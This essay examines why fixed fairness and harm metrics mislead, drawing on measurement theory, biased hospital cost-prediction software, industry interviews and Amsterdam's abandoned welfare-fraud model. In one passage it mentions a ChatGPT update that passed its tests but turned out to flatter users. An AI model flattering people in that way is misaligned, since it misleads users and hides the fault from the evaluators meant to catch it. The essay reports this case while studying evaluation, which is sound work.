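# The limits of fixed numeric metrics for judging fairness, harm and misuse in AI

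## What a metric measures and what it assumes

Responsible AI is the usual name for work inside organisations to find and reduce unfairness, harm and misuse from AI systems. Companies that sell chatbots, employers that screen applicants with software and cities that use algorithms to check welfare claims all do this work. Much of it relies on metrics. A metric is a rule that turns observations of a system into a number, for instance the share of a chatbot's answers that reviewers mark as harmful. Organisations often set a threshold for a metric, which is the value at which a system passes, fails or triggers some further duty. A fixed metric is one that people choose before the system goes into use and apply in the same way in every setting.

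Fixed metrics are useful because a team can rerun them with little effort after each change, an outsider can check the result, and engineers get the target they tend to ask for. It is also harder to explain away missing a number announced in advance than breaking a general promise to be fair. But whether the number can show that a system is fair, harmful or open to misuse depends on steps that come before any calculation.

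### From construct to number

Fairness, health need and a teacher's skill are constructs, things we want to know about but cannot observe directly. Measuring a construct requires an observable proxy, and every proxy comes with assumptions. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought this vocabulary from the social sciences into computer science. Its first example is height, where even a simple measurement depends on whether shoes count and whether standing height is the relevant length for someone who uses a wheelchair. Socioeconomic status requires much bigger assumptions. Income is an easy proxy for it, but understates the status of an artist who earns little and owns a great deal.

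In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) divide measurement into four levels, from idea to number. Their running example is text that demeans social groups, produced by a system built on a language model (the kind of AI that generates text).

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
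2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition. It names the groups that count and the observable signs to look for, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal, an object or a disease. It also states how the signs combine, in this case by adding up the occurrences.
3. The measurement instrument is the practical apparatus: written guidelines, the people or software that apply them, and the procedure for totalling the results.
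4. The measurements are the numbers that come out when someone applies the instrument to a sample of the system's output.

What a metric measures also depends on the sample of outputs. Outputs from ordinary use can show how often a typical user will see demeaning text, while outputs from users trying to provoke the system are more useful to people building defences.

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often jump from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, define stereotypes broadly and then rely on paid online workers, who have to use their own ideas of what counts as one. They may disagree, for example, about whether to include a factually true generalisation about a group. This makes it hard to say what the resulting score measures. Skipping the definition also makes it harder for people to challenge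 what a test leaves out. A disabled person can read a list of demeaning patterns and object that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational", but few people could raise that objection if all they had was the scoring code.

The definition of harm hidden in a test's scoring procedure can greatly change its results. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared five popular tests of harmful output, all of which take their categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. The study put each test's prompts to 13 open language models and graded the same answers with all five scoring procedures. On the prompts from a test called ForbiddenQuestions, that test's own scorer marked 97% of answers unsafe, while the scorer from JailbreakBench marked about 12%. Because the answers were identical, the whole gap comes from the scoring. The ForbiddenQuestions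 scorer flags almost anything that resembles an answer, while JailbreakBench's checks for specific harmful details. The scores were still of some use, because the models at either end of the safety ranking mostly stayed there across different combinations of prompts and scorer. Models in the middle moved more, and one tuned for finance ranged over nine of the 13 places.

### Reliability and validity

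Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Jacobs and Wallach give an example of an unreliable measure, a statistical model that a New York City school district used to rate a teacher, Tim Clifford, from pupils' test results. He scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, but teachers do not change that much in a year. Reliability checks can be very simple. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income over a period that began on the date of the claim, so it could count two ordinary monthly paydays in one period and treat them as double the wage. The developers might have found this fault before claimants lost money if they had moved the start date and compared the results.

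*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language-model evaluations fail, points out that a test can give the same score every time while leaving out much of the construct it is meant to measure. Validity is how well a measurement captures that construct, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven kinds.

- Face validity: do the results look plausible at all? Clifford's did not.
- Content validity: does the measure cover the construct, all of it and nothing else? Contestedness belongs here. Where people hold rival understandings of a construct, one measure is unlikely to cover them all, and whoever builds it should state which understanding they chose.
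- Convergent validity: does the measure agree with other, already validated measures of the same thing?
- Discriminant validity: does it track some other construct by accident?
- Predictive validity: does it predict things that ought to go with the construct but played no part in the calculation? Height should predict weight to some extent.
- Hypothesis validity: do the results support what researchers have good reason to believe about the construct, for example that people of lower social and economic status tend to be in worse health?
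- Consequential validity: what happens when people use the measure?

The last of these, consequences, is the least obvious. Jacobs and Wallach, following the testing theorist Samuel Messick, count them as part of validity because using a measure can change what it measures. When US school districts tied jobs and resources to scores like Clifford's, teachers began teaching to the test, and "effective teaching" came to mean something narrower. One could reasonably treat consequences as a matter of ethics instead, since misusing a ruler doesn't make it less accurate. All seven kinds of validity are matters of degree, so no single pass mark can establish that a measure is valid.

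Few developers of AI tests check how their results compare with those of other tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 56 tests, using 53 models. Tests that claimed to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. That alone does not prove any of them wrong, since two tests can reasonably define the same concept in different ways. BBQ-accuracy has a clearer problem. It is supposed to measure social bias, but its rankings were closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests, so a better "bias" score may partly reflect better reasoning. It is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a commercial model.

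### Cost as a proxy for health need

The best-documented case of a proxy going wrong comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to pick the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if the software's risk score put them in the top 3%. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more. It did not use race as an input.

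The researchers tested whether the score was calibrated across groups, that is, whether Black and white patients with the same score $R$ went on to have the same average outcome $Y$:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

The software roughly passed the fairness formula when $Y$ was cost, but failed the same formula when $Y$ was illness. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8.

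The explanation is that Black patients receive less care than equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the researchers found that Black patients' medical costs were $1,801 lower per year than white patients'. The researchers point to practical barriers to reaching a doctor, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Software that predicts cost accurately will therefore treat a sick Black patient as healthier than an equally sick white one.

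Two figures describe how the list of flagged patients changes when illness replaces cost. The better-known one, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers swapped healthier white patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They also trained new predictors on the hospital's data, and the change was smaller. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the predictor aimed at total cost and 26.7%, almost double, when it aimed at chronic conditions. The second comparison is the better guide to what a hospital could expect from changing the target.

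Anyone who checked the software against its own target would have found it sound. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared its scores with a better metric, a count of each patient's illnesses. That count is also a proxy, and because it depends on a doctor having made the diagnosis, it probably understates illness among people who see doctors less. The researchers therefore also compared test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and found the same pattern.

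Human judgement corrected very little. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that figure 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%. The simulations leave out administrative limits that the doctors faced, so the comparison is slightly unfair to them. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that a person at the end of the process will correct a bad score.

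### Disagreement, drift and new settings

In the hospital case, nearly everyone could accept that the programme should go to the sickest patients, but people often disagree about the construct itself. Some hold that fairness means treating similar individuals alike, others that it means treating groups equally, and a system can treat groups equally while wronging particular people. Jacobs and Wallach regard many disputes over fairness formulas as disputes about values, expressed in mathematics that makes it harder for the people the systems affect to take part. Better data will not settle such a dispute, as Amsterdam found when it tried to build a fair welfare check.

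Even when everyone agrees on the construct, a proxy can stop tracking it. Cost was a poor proxy for need from the start, without anyone gaming it, but a good proxy can become a poor one when people are under pressure to improve their results on it. *Goodhart's Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, quotes Strathern's 1997 wording of the rule named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general pattern as over-optimisation. A metric helps people improve a system up to a point, after which further effort on the metric achieves nothing or does damage. Teaching to the test is a familiar example. The problem is worst for metrics with a threshold, because people are under pressure to meet it.

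A change of setting can also invalidate a measure that worked well where it was first used. Wallach and colleagues hold that users must re-examine an instrument's validity each time they take it into a new context. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a software package for fairness testing, calls the failure to do so the portability trap. Its example is software for screening nursing applicants that someone reuses for jobs in information technology, where the skills and the mix of men and women are different. Fixed metrics are prone to this problem by definition, because they are meant to be applied the same way everywhere.

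### Repairing the metric

Some researchers think much of the trouble with fairness metrics can be fixed. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) draw on their studies of recommender systems, the software that chooses which jobs, articles or products to show each user. Researchers have used more than 30 metrics to judge the fairness of these systems, and several have mathematical faults. Some fail because they divide by zero. Others are meant to run from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair) but can only give scores between, say, 0.3 and 0.6, so a score of 0.5 looks average but is close to the worst possible. Still others stay near 0 whatever the system does, so an unfair system looks almost perfectly fair.

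Rampisela and colleagues rewrote faulty formulas and rescaled them so that the end points mean what they appear to mean. For anyone designing a new metric they propose five questions:

- Which inputs break the arithmetic?
- What is the metric's range, and how should people read it?
- Which inputs produce the lowest and highest scores?
- How sensitive is the score to changes in the input?
- Does it merely repeat what an existing metric already shows?

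Rampisela and colleagues call these guidelines the bare minimum, which seems right, because the five questions are easy to answer and a metric that fails them is not worth debating. But the questions concern the formula. Health-care cost would pass most of them because it has a natural zero and a clear unit, and it responds to changes in care. None of the questions would have prompted anyone to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. Rampisela and colleagues want users, social scientists, ethicists and policymakers to help choose the metrics that go into regulation.

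The hospital software is stronger evidence for the repair view. Its manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases of this kind can be fixed if someone understands the field well enough to find a better target. They had an agreed aim, a second measure of illness in the records, and a willing manufacturer. Many attempts to measure fairness or harm lack at least one of these.

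Even a sound metric does not determine what score is acceptable. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of nearly 800 measures for 11 ethical principles, found that many offer no guidance on setting a meaningful threshold. It also found that most test the model or its output, often far from where people experience the harm.

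## Product teams that ask which number they must reach

Some engineers respond to a fairness test by asking what score they need to pass. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed a man who had recommended fairness toolkits to engineers. This software shows how well a model works for different groups of people. The engineers would ask him, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer and no legal standard to provide one.

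The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. They had contacted more than 150, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Only four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, so the study mostly gives one side's account of its dealings with product teams. It is therefore weak evidence of how common each problem is, but the interviews help explain why people on both sides act as they do. The study gives interviewees invented names.

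A threshold means little until someone decides what the percentage is a percentage of. Suppose a model picks scholarship winners from two groups of 100 applicants. Fifty people in group A and 25 in group B meet the scholarship's criteria, and the model picks exactly those 75. One common fairness metric, disparate impact, compares the share of each group that the model selects:

$$\frac{25/100}{50/100} = 50\%$$

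Another, equal opportunity, compares the share of each group's qualified applicants that the model selects:

$$\frac{25/25}{50/50} = 100\%$$

The same model fails an 80% threshold on disparate impact and gets a perfect result on equal opportunity. Running the toolkit will not settle which metric to use, because someone has to decide whether the scholarship should offset whatever produced the gap between 50 and 25 or whether to take that gap as given.

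### Why engineering organisations want targets

The engineers' question makes sense because many technology companies steer their teams with "North Star" metrics, a few numbers such as revenue or monthly users that everyone works to improve. Each team also has its own sub-metrics and quarterly goals. A request to be fair, with no number attached, doesn't fit among these metrics and goals.

Siva, a director at a large company, told Ali and colleagues that almost everything he oversaw required automation. He had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. He said that small teams could not keep auditing every product, and that "launches are reviewed, there are launch metrics." He was right that a few specialists cannot study everything a large company makes. But they can write a test that hundreds of engineers run themselves, and a threshold lets those engineers act on the result without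 consulting the specialists again. The launch metrics are less reassuring, because they only reveal the kinds of problem that somebody designed them to detect. Siva said that fairness problems rarely surfaced, yet academics had repeatedly criticised his company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms.

Product teams also often choose between two versions of a feature with an A/B test, which gives each version to different users and compares their behaviour. A fairness score can go in the same table as clicks and revenue, but someone has to argue every time for the importance of an interview with a user who felt insulted, because it does not fit in that table.

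Product teams also work to launch dates that company leaders set to beat investors' expectations, and product managers control the time available. Sam, who had worked at a large company, found colleagues friendly but under pressure: "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams often came to the ethics staff only after they had trained a model. By then, a threshold is one of the few kinds of advice they still have time to use. Teams that come earlier can still change the design or drop AI from the feature altogether. Several interviewees described cases where they thought dropping AI was the right solution.

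Careers depend on the same numbers. Managers were likely to judge people by their contribution to the North Star metrics, so an engineer who delayed a launch to look into a fairness problem took a personal risk. Rakova et al. (2020) had already found something similar in 26 interviews at 19 organisations. Eleven of the 26 interviewees volunteered for responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and many volunteers struggled to explain it in performance reviews. People in product teams often had to describe their work in standard business figures such as clicks or churn (the rate at which customers leave), whether or not those figures were very relevant.

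Understandably, ethics staff often want a metric of their own. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, was once told that a North Star metric for fairness, backed by the chief executive, "would have just changed everything." Several other interviewees were trying to define fairness metrics. Ali and colleagues suspect that some of this time would have been better spent on practices likely to reduce harm.

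Some of the people Rakova et al. interviewed thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having none, and several wanted engineers to accept that predefined numbers cannot fix problems that keep changing. Yet when asked about an ideal future, interviewees wanted responsible AI to count in product teams' key performance indicators, the figures managers use to judge a team. These views are compatible, because even a crude fairness indicator may get a team the staff and time to examine fairness properly. The risk is that the team may spend that time improving the indicator instead of examining fairness.

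### Engagement already had its numbers

James, a doctoral student, spent an internship at a large company whose business depended on engagement, meaning how much people use a product. His job was to measure the case for adding friction, that is, deliberately slowing people down to make the company's AI products more responsible. To win the argument, his team needed evidence that the platform caused harm in the real world, concrete enough to show that the company would lose more money by leaving things alone than by holding engagement back. In symbols, the team had to show that

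$$p \times L > C$$

where $C$ is the revenue the company gives up by reducing engagement, $L$ is what a future harm would cost the company, and $p$ is the probability that the change prevents it. The company could estimate $C$ fairly easily, because it already measured engagement and could test a change on some of its users. But $p$ and $L$ concern events that have not happened yet. James compared the task to predicting the future, and did not think he saw any evidence that strong while he was there. The company's data systems also gave little support to anyone looking for it. Without the evidence, engagement remained the priority.

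This test would be lopsided even with perfect information, because $L$ includes only harm that becomes a cost to the company. It leaves out the suffering of people who keep using the product despite being harmed, and of people who never used it.

There is a reasonable case for demanding evidence, because almost any feature could hurt someone and a company that gave way to every worry would release nothing. Measurement can also help the people who raise concerns. Product teams often feared that fairness changes would make their models less accurate, and Dave found that in practice they did not. But none of the interviewees describes product teams having to show that extra engagement is harmless. When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. OpenAI had to choose which side that would be when it decided whether to launch a ChatGPT update that had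 passed its tests but turned out to flatter users.

Other companies show the same imbalance. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One of them said that the arguments for ethics work were "not the same as saying this can contribute 20% to our main goal metric". Success is also hard to prove, because a team that prevents a harm has no harm to point to afterwards, and this makes its budget difficult to defend.

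### What shared measurement achieved

Some of these companies had largely given ethics staff the numbers they wanted. Ahlawat and colleagues describe how an ethics team would write a metric for one product, check that it was useful there, package it for others, and eventually build it into the company-wide systems for developing and testing models. At some companies, measures of fairness or toxicity appeared automatically in the A/B testing platform. Engineers could see in one place how a change affected both business figures and fairness, and testing for fairness became a normal part of their work. Ethics teams no longer had to send someone to every product team, and different products were tested in the same way.

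Teams had to adapt the metrics to make them usable. A global company can divide its users into hundreds of subgroups, too many to review one by one, so one team looked for summaries such as how much results varied between subgroups and which subgroups were outliers. Companies also often lacked data on race or other characteristics, so some teams used language, region or postcode as a proxy. Another team measured inequality in individual users' experiences, regardless of group, because reducing it seemed likely to reduce differences between groups too. These workarounds are sensible, but each adds an assumption that needs checking.

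The pipelines did much less to change products. One interviewee said of a fairness metric in an A/B testing platform, "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action ..." Measuring a problem doesn't interfere with anyone's goals, but fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature. An applied scientist brought in before a major launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

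Ethics teams made the most progress when they could present a problem as a legal risk, a product flaw or a public relations crisis. Other issues tended to lose priority. At some companies, work on explaining models' decisions and giving users more control lost resources to legal compliance. Fixing problems that affected few users was hard to justify because it would not change a headline number. One engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team resisted because such a "little sliver of content" would not help its main goals.

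Misuse was handled similarly. An ethics team working on a generative AI product wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs, but the product team considered that functionality an exciting feature to sell. The product team kept the feature and accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

Bad metrics do not explain all of this. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem carried no legal risk in the near future, and fixing it would seriously hurt product results, there was "virtually no way" to get the work started. A good fairness metric would make the problem clearer in that situation, but it would not help much, because the people looking at it had already decided not to fix the problem and the ethics teams lacked the authority to insist.

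### Routine tests and the people who run them

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of how people who build AI in companies approach responsible AI. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only papers that drew on methods such as interviews, surveys or workshops with people in industry. Two reviewers took structured notes on the papers, and the whole group helped sort the notes into themes.

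In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never run a fairness test. The rest often ran one after a public scandal, or came across bias by chance. Studies published after 2023 more often describe established procedures, and for some developers testing had become a habit. Some teams now look for bias in their training data while they are still deciding what problem the model should solve. The trend is believable, but the evidence is mostly what people say about their own work, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the research also concerns older kinds of machine learning, so it is unclear how much of it applies to the companies that build today's chatbots.

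More than 120 of the papers report that practitioners, even those with responsible AI duties, often lack the training to do this testing well. Many who want to use a fairness toolkit do not understand the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity, the two metrics that gave 50% and 100% for the same scholarship model. Others believe they can remove bias against women by deleting the column that records sex. Toolkits that offer more metrics also make it easier to find one that a model passes. Balayn and colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what the metrics meant or whether they suited the task, then tried to justify the model with the ones they picked.

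Deng and colleagues found that the toolkits concentrate on a model's outputs and offer little help with earlier stages, such as how workers label the training data or how a team defines the problem. Such a toolkit would not have revealed the fault in the hospital software to users who compared predicted costs with actual costs. Toolkits built for yes-or-no predictions also transfer poorly to conversation, where practitioners may worry about emotional manipulation or an inappropriate tone.

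Researchers have proposed toolkits that could fix some of this by explaining what each metric measures, when it is appropriate and how it can fail. These would help an engineer who doesn't know which metric to use, but would be less useful to one who has a deadline and has already found a metric with a good score.

### Proxies and labels as ethical choices

The stages that output tests miss can matter more than the score. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. They came from settings including law enforcement, business, research and survivor support. The interviewees disagreed about what a responsible system should record, infer and leave alone, even though everyone in this field broadly wants to reduce exploitation. Indifference therefore cannot fully explain why the field's systems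 differ.

Trafficking is hard to observe, so developers rely on proxies. Some systems look for suspicious features in escort advertisements, but the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. Commonly proposed signs of labour trafficking also appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. A developer who uses these signs accepts that some people who are not victims will come under suspicion and may be surveilled or profiled.

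A researcher at an international organisation pointed out that changes in official trafficking records reflect how many people received help rather than how many were exploited. If the number of recorded cases rises, trafficking may be getting worse, or support services may be reaching more victims.

An interviewee who built tools for police and border agencies objected to a common way of classifying vulnerability, pointing out that if only women and children get priority, no man can ever rank as highly vulnerable. A model trained on such labels could reproduce them perfectly. An accuracy test would then mark the model correct each time it ranked an exploited man as less vulnerable.

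The same thing can happen with "risk". One interviewee worked with a commercial platform that used outside data to sort supply chains into low, medium and high risk. Another, who advised civil society organisations, questioned whether such scores help workers. A company can lower its own risk by avoiding a suspect supplier, but this may leave the supplier's workers no better off.

Some of the most careful decisions were about what data not to collect. One team was building a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation, and frontline staff supported adding photographs to tell apart people with similar names. The team decided that photographs carried too much risk of harm to the workers. The designers of a support chatbot assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so they required no accounts, collected no IP addresses, and added a quick-exit button. A metric based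 on the system's outputs would not capture most of these choices. It might even give the system a lower score for them, since extra data could make the system more accurate.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore want developers to record their reasoning as they go, including the options they rejected, so that others can examine it. Their evidence is limited because they relied on what interviewees told them, did not watch anyone build or use a system, and did not interview survivors or workers. But their examples show that a team can make an ethical choice while believing the choice is only technical.

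### What happens without numbers

Teams would not necessarily do better without metrics. Problems that nobody measures are easy to ignore, and careful judgement does not automatically replace a missing metric. The organisations that Rakova et al. studied usually acted because of bad publicity, legal requirements or the persistence of individual employees. One employee shared screenshots of harmful results to build support. Most interviewees said the lack of suitable metrics was one of their biggest difficulties, because it kept them from showing the value of their work. Ali and colleagues likewise found that whether anyone dealt with a problem could depend on personalities and office politics. Requiring every team to report a mediocre metric may well be fairer than leaving the outcome to those factors.

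Numbers from outside a product team can also put pressure on a company. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined commercial software that classifies gender from photographs of faces. It used a dermatologist-approved skin-type scale to check two collections of photographs that researchers used to test face analysis. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other.

An overall accuracy score from collections like these says little about darker-skinned people. Suppose that software makes no mistakes on lighter-skinned faces and gets one in three darker-skinned faces wrong. On the second collection, its overall error rate would be

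$$0.138 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 4.6\%$$

and its developers could truthfully report an accuracy of more than 95%. Buolamwini and Gebru exposed differences in accuracy between groups by breaking the results down by skin type and gender. The repair to the number was simple, but somebody first had to suspect that the average was hiding something.

*Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* (Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky, 2024) says that measurements like this one have led to some of the most influential fairness improvements in AI models. Its other example is a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The paper mentions both cases only briefly and does not trace what each company changed. Interviews by Rakova et al. suggest a wider effect. A published number had given employees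 a question to ask in meetings that their managers took seriously: "What if ProPublica found out about ...?"

These successes do not justify the launch threshold. Buolamwini and Gebru were looking for differences that an existing score had hidden, whereas a product team with a fixed target is trying to pass. Their audit also measured accuracy at guessing gender, a task some people object to altogether. Transgender and non-binary people may not want software to guess their gender, even if its error rates are equal for women and men.

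### Several benchmarks instead of one ranking

Wang and colleagues want to keep measuring models but stop ranking them. They define a benchmark as a set of test data together with a metric. A leaderboard ranks models by a single score, which may be an average over many benchmarks. They argue that many criticisms of fairness benchmarks are really criticisms of leaderboards.

An average can hide important changes in the scores behind it. For example, some blind and partially sighted people want image captions to mention the apparent gender of the people pictured, because it helps them understand the scene. But a caption that gets someone's gender wrong can demean them. One benchmark might reward correct guesses about gender and another might reward not guessing. A captioning model could improve on one, get worse on the other and keep the same average, although the change would matter a great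 deal to both groups of people.

Some fairness metrics conflict mathematically. In most real settings, a model that makes yes-or-no predictions cannot have equal error rates across groups and also be calibrated (as the hospital software roughly was for cost). Optimising hard for a single metric can also cause harm by itself. A developer can equalise results by making them worse for the groups that were doing well, or lower a vulgarity score by deleting harmless uses of slurs that people have reclaimed.

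Wang and colleagues propose benchmark suites, which are collections of tests with separate results. A suite should try to cover the whole construct and state which harms it leaves out. In their example, a university wants a language model to help select scholarship winners. One model ignores race and another takes it into account. Separate scores would show this difference, and the university could choose based on the scholarship's purpose and the applicable law, without having to decide which model is fairer in general.

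Existing suites fall well short of this. Wang and colleagues found that several prominent suites, including the evaluations Anthropic published with its Claude 3 models in 2024, tested the fairness of text generation only through multiple-choice questions. A model's choice between fixed answers does not reliably predict what it will write freely. Suites also work poorly for groups with too few members for reliable statistics, so Wang and colleagues want people to study those cases qualitatively. Some of the best solutions lie outside the model. For example, courts can text defendants reminders of their hearings, which removes much of the need to predict who will fail to appear.

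Even with a suite, the engineer still doesn't know whether to aim for 80% or 85%. Wang and colleagues say that where people understand an application well, experts can discuss the results and even draw up a ranking for that one use, provided they state which values they put first. The engineer would then have a target, and anyone who disagreed with it could see what to argue against. But that discussion takes time and knowledge. A team with three months until launch and no training in fairness metrics may instead run the whole suite and report the scores it likes.

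## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to decide which welfare applications its fraud investigators should examine. Unlike a product team with a launch date, the city could spend years on the project. It consulted experts and welfare recipients, and it could explain why it chose its fairness metric. It still could not show that the system was fair, and it abandoned the project in November 2023.

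The project is unusually well documented because the city gave its code and paperwork to journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how the investigative newsroom tested the model. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), written with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, adds interviews with the people involved. European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests and city officials ran them on the real data. The journalists received only the totals and had to trust the city's figures. The city could not reproduce all of its earlier results exactly, although the overall findings stayed the same.

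### A model to choose whom to investigate

A caseworker checks each welfare application in Amsterdam and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Payments may arrive late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who now advises the city on welfare policy. In those cases, he said, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

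Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first look at an application. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. One internal document predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. Officials also had in mind a national scandal over an algorithm the Dutch government had used to look for fraud in child care benefits. Authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

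The model used 15 facts about each applicant, called features, such as total assets, the number of addresses on file and any previous benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56 for further investigation. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see which features raised a score.

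A flag did not automatically lead to rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the entry on Smart Check in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. This label was a loose proxy for an incorrect application, and the city admitted that staff interpreted it subjectively. The sample was also unrepresentative, because it included only people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of the cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a University of Amsterdam lab that the city consulted, pointed out that the model could pick up old biases from this data. If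 caseworkers had wrongly faulted one ethnic group more often, the model could wrongly associate that group with more fraud.

### Four ways to count wrongful flags

A confusion matrix is a table that sorts a model's decisions into correct flags, wrong flags, correct decisions not to flag and wrong decisions not to flag. The figures below convert Lighthouse Reports' percentages for the city's first model into counts per 1,000 applicants with Dutch citizenship and per 1,000 without it.

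| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged (true positives, TP) | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged (false positives, FP) | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly left alone (false negatives, FN) | 261 | 243 |
| Rightly left alone (true negatives, TN) | 393 | 226 |

One can compare the two groups in several ways. Four of them matter here.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
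|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Equality in the share of applicants flagged is called statistical parity. The other three measures all count the same wrongly flagged people but divide by different totals, and they lead to very different conclusions. The model was 29% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one when measured by false positive share, and 70% more likely when measured by false positive rate, which divides by the number of people who did not warrant investigation. Dutch applicants fared worse by false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags on them were wrong.

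The city chose to equalise false positive share because officials wanted each group to carry an equal part of the burden of investigations without good cause. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it concerned the efficiency of the model's predictions more than its effect on vulnerable groups. False positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because a city only has to check the people the model flags. For the false positive rate, it also has to know which of the others would have been cleared.

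False positive share, however, divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, including those whose applications did warrant investigation. In these data, that was about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants. Suppose the city had equalized the shares, wrongly flagging 150 of every 1,000 applicants in each group. Those 150 would come from 530 Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate (28% of them), but from only 403 such non-Dutch applicants (37%). A non-Dutch person with a faultless application would still be more likely to be wrongly flagged. Equal shares also don't limit how many people are wrongly flagged, since by this measure wrongly flagging 5% of each group is as fair as wrongly flagging 30%.

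The 47% and 60% figures are weak evidence about welfare applicants in general. They are similar to the figures for the training cases, many of which involved people who had already aroused suspicion.

### From the first test to the live pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Measured by false positive share, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers were less biased overall, and in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging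 women and Dutch nationals.

The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they fixed this bias, so they reweighted the training data, changing how much each case counted as the model learned. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. They did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and the label, so the model relied less on features that tend to go with nationality. The city did not try to correct the model's other biases.

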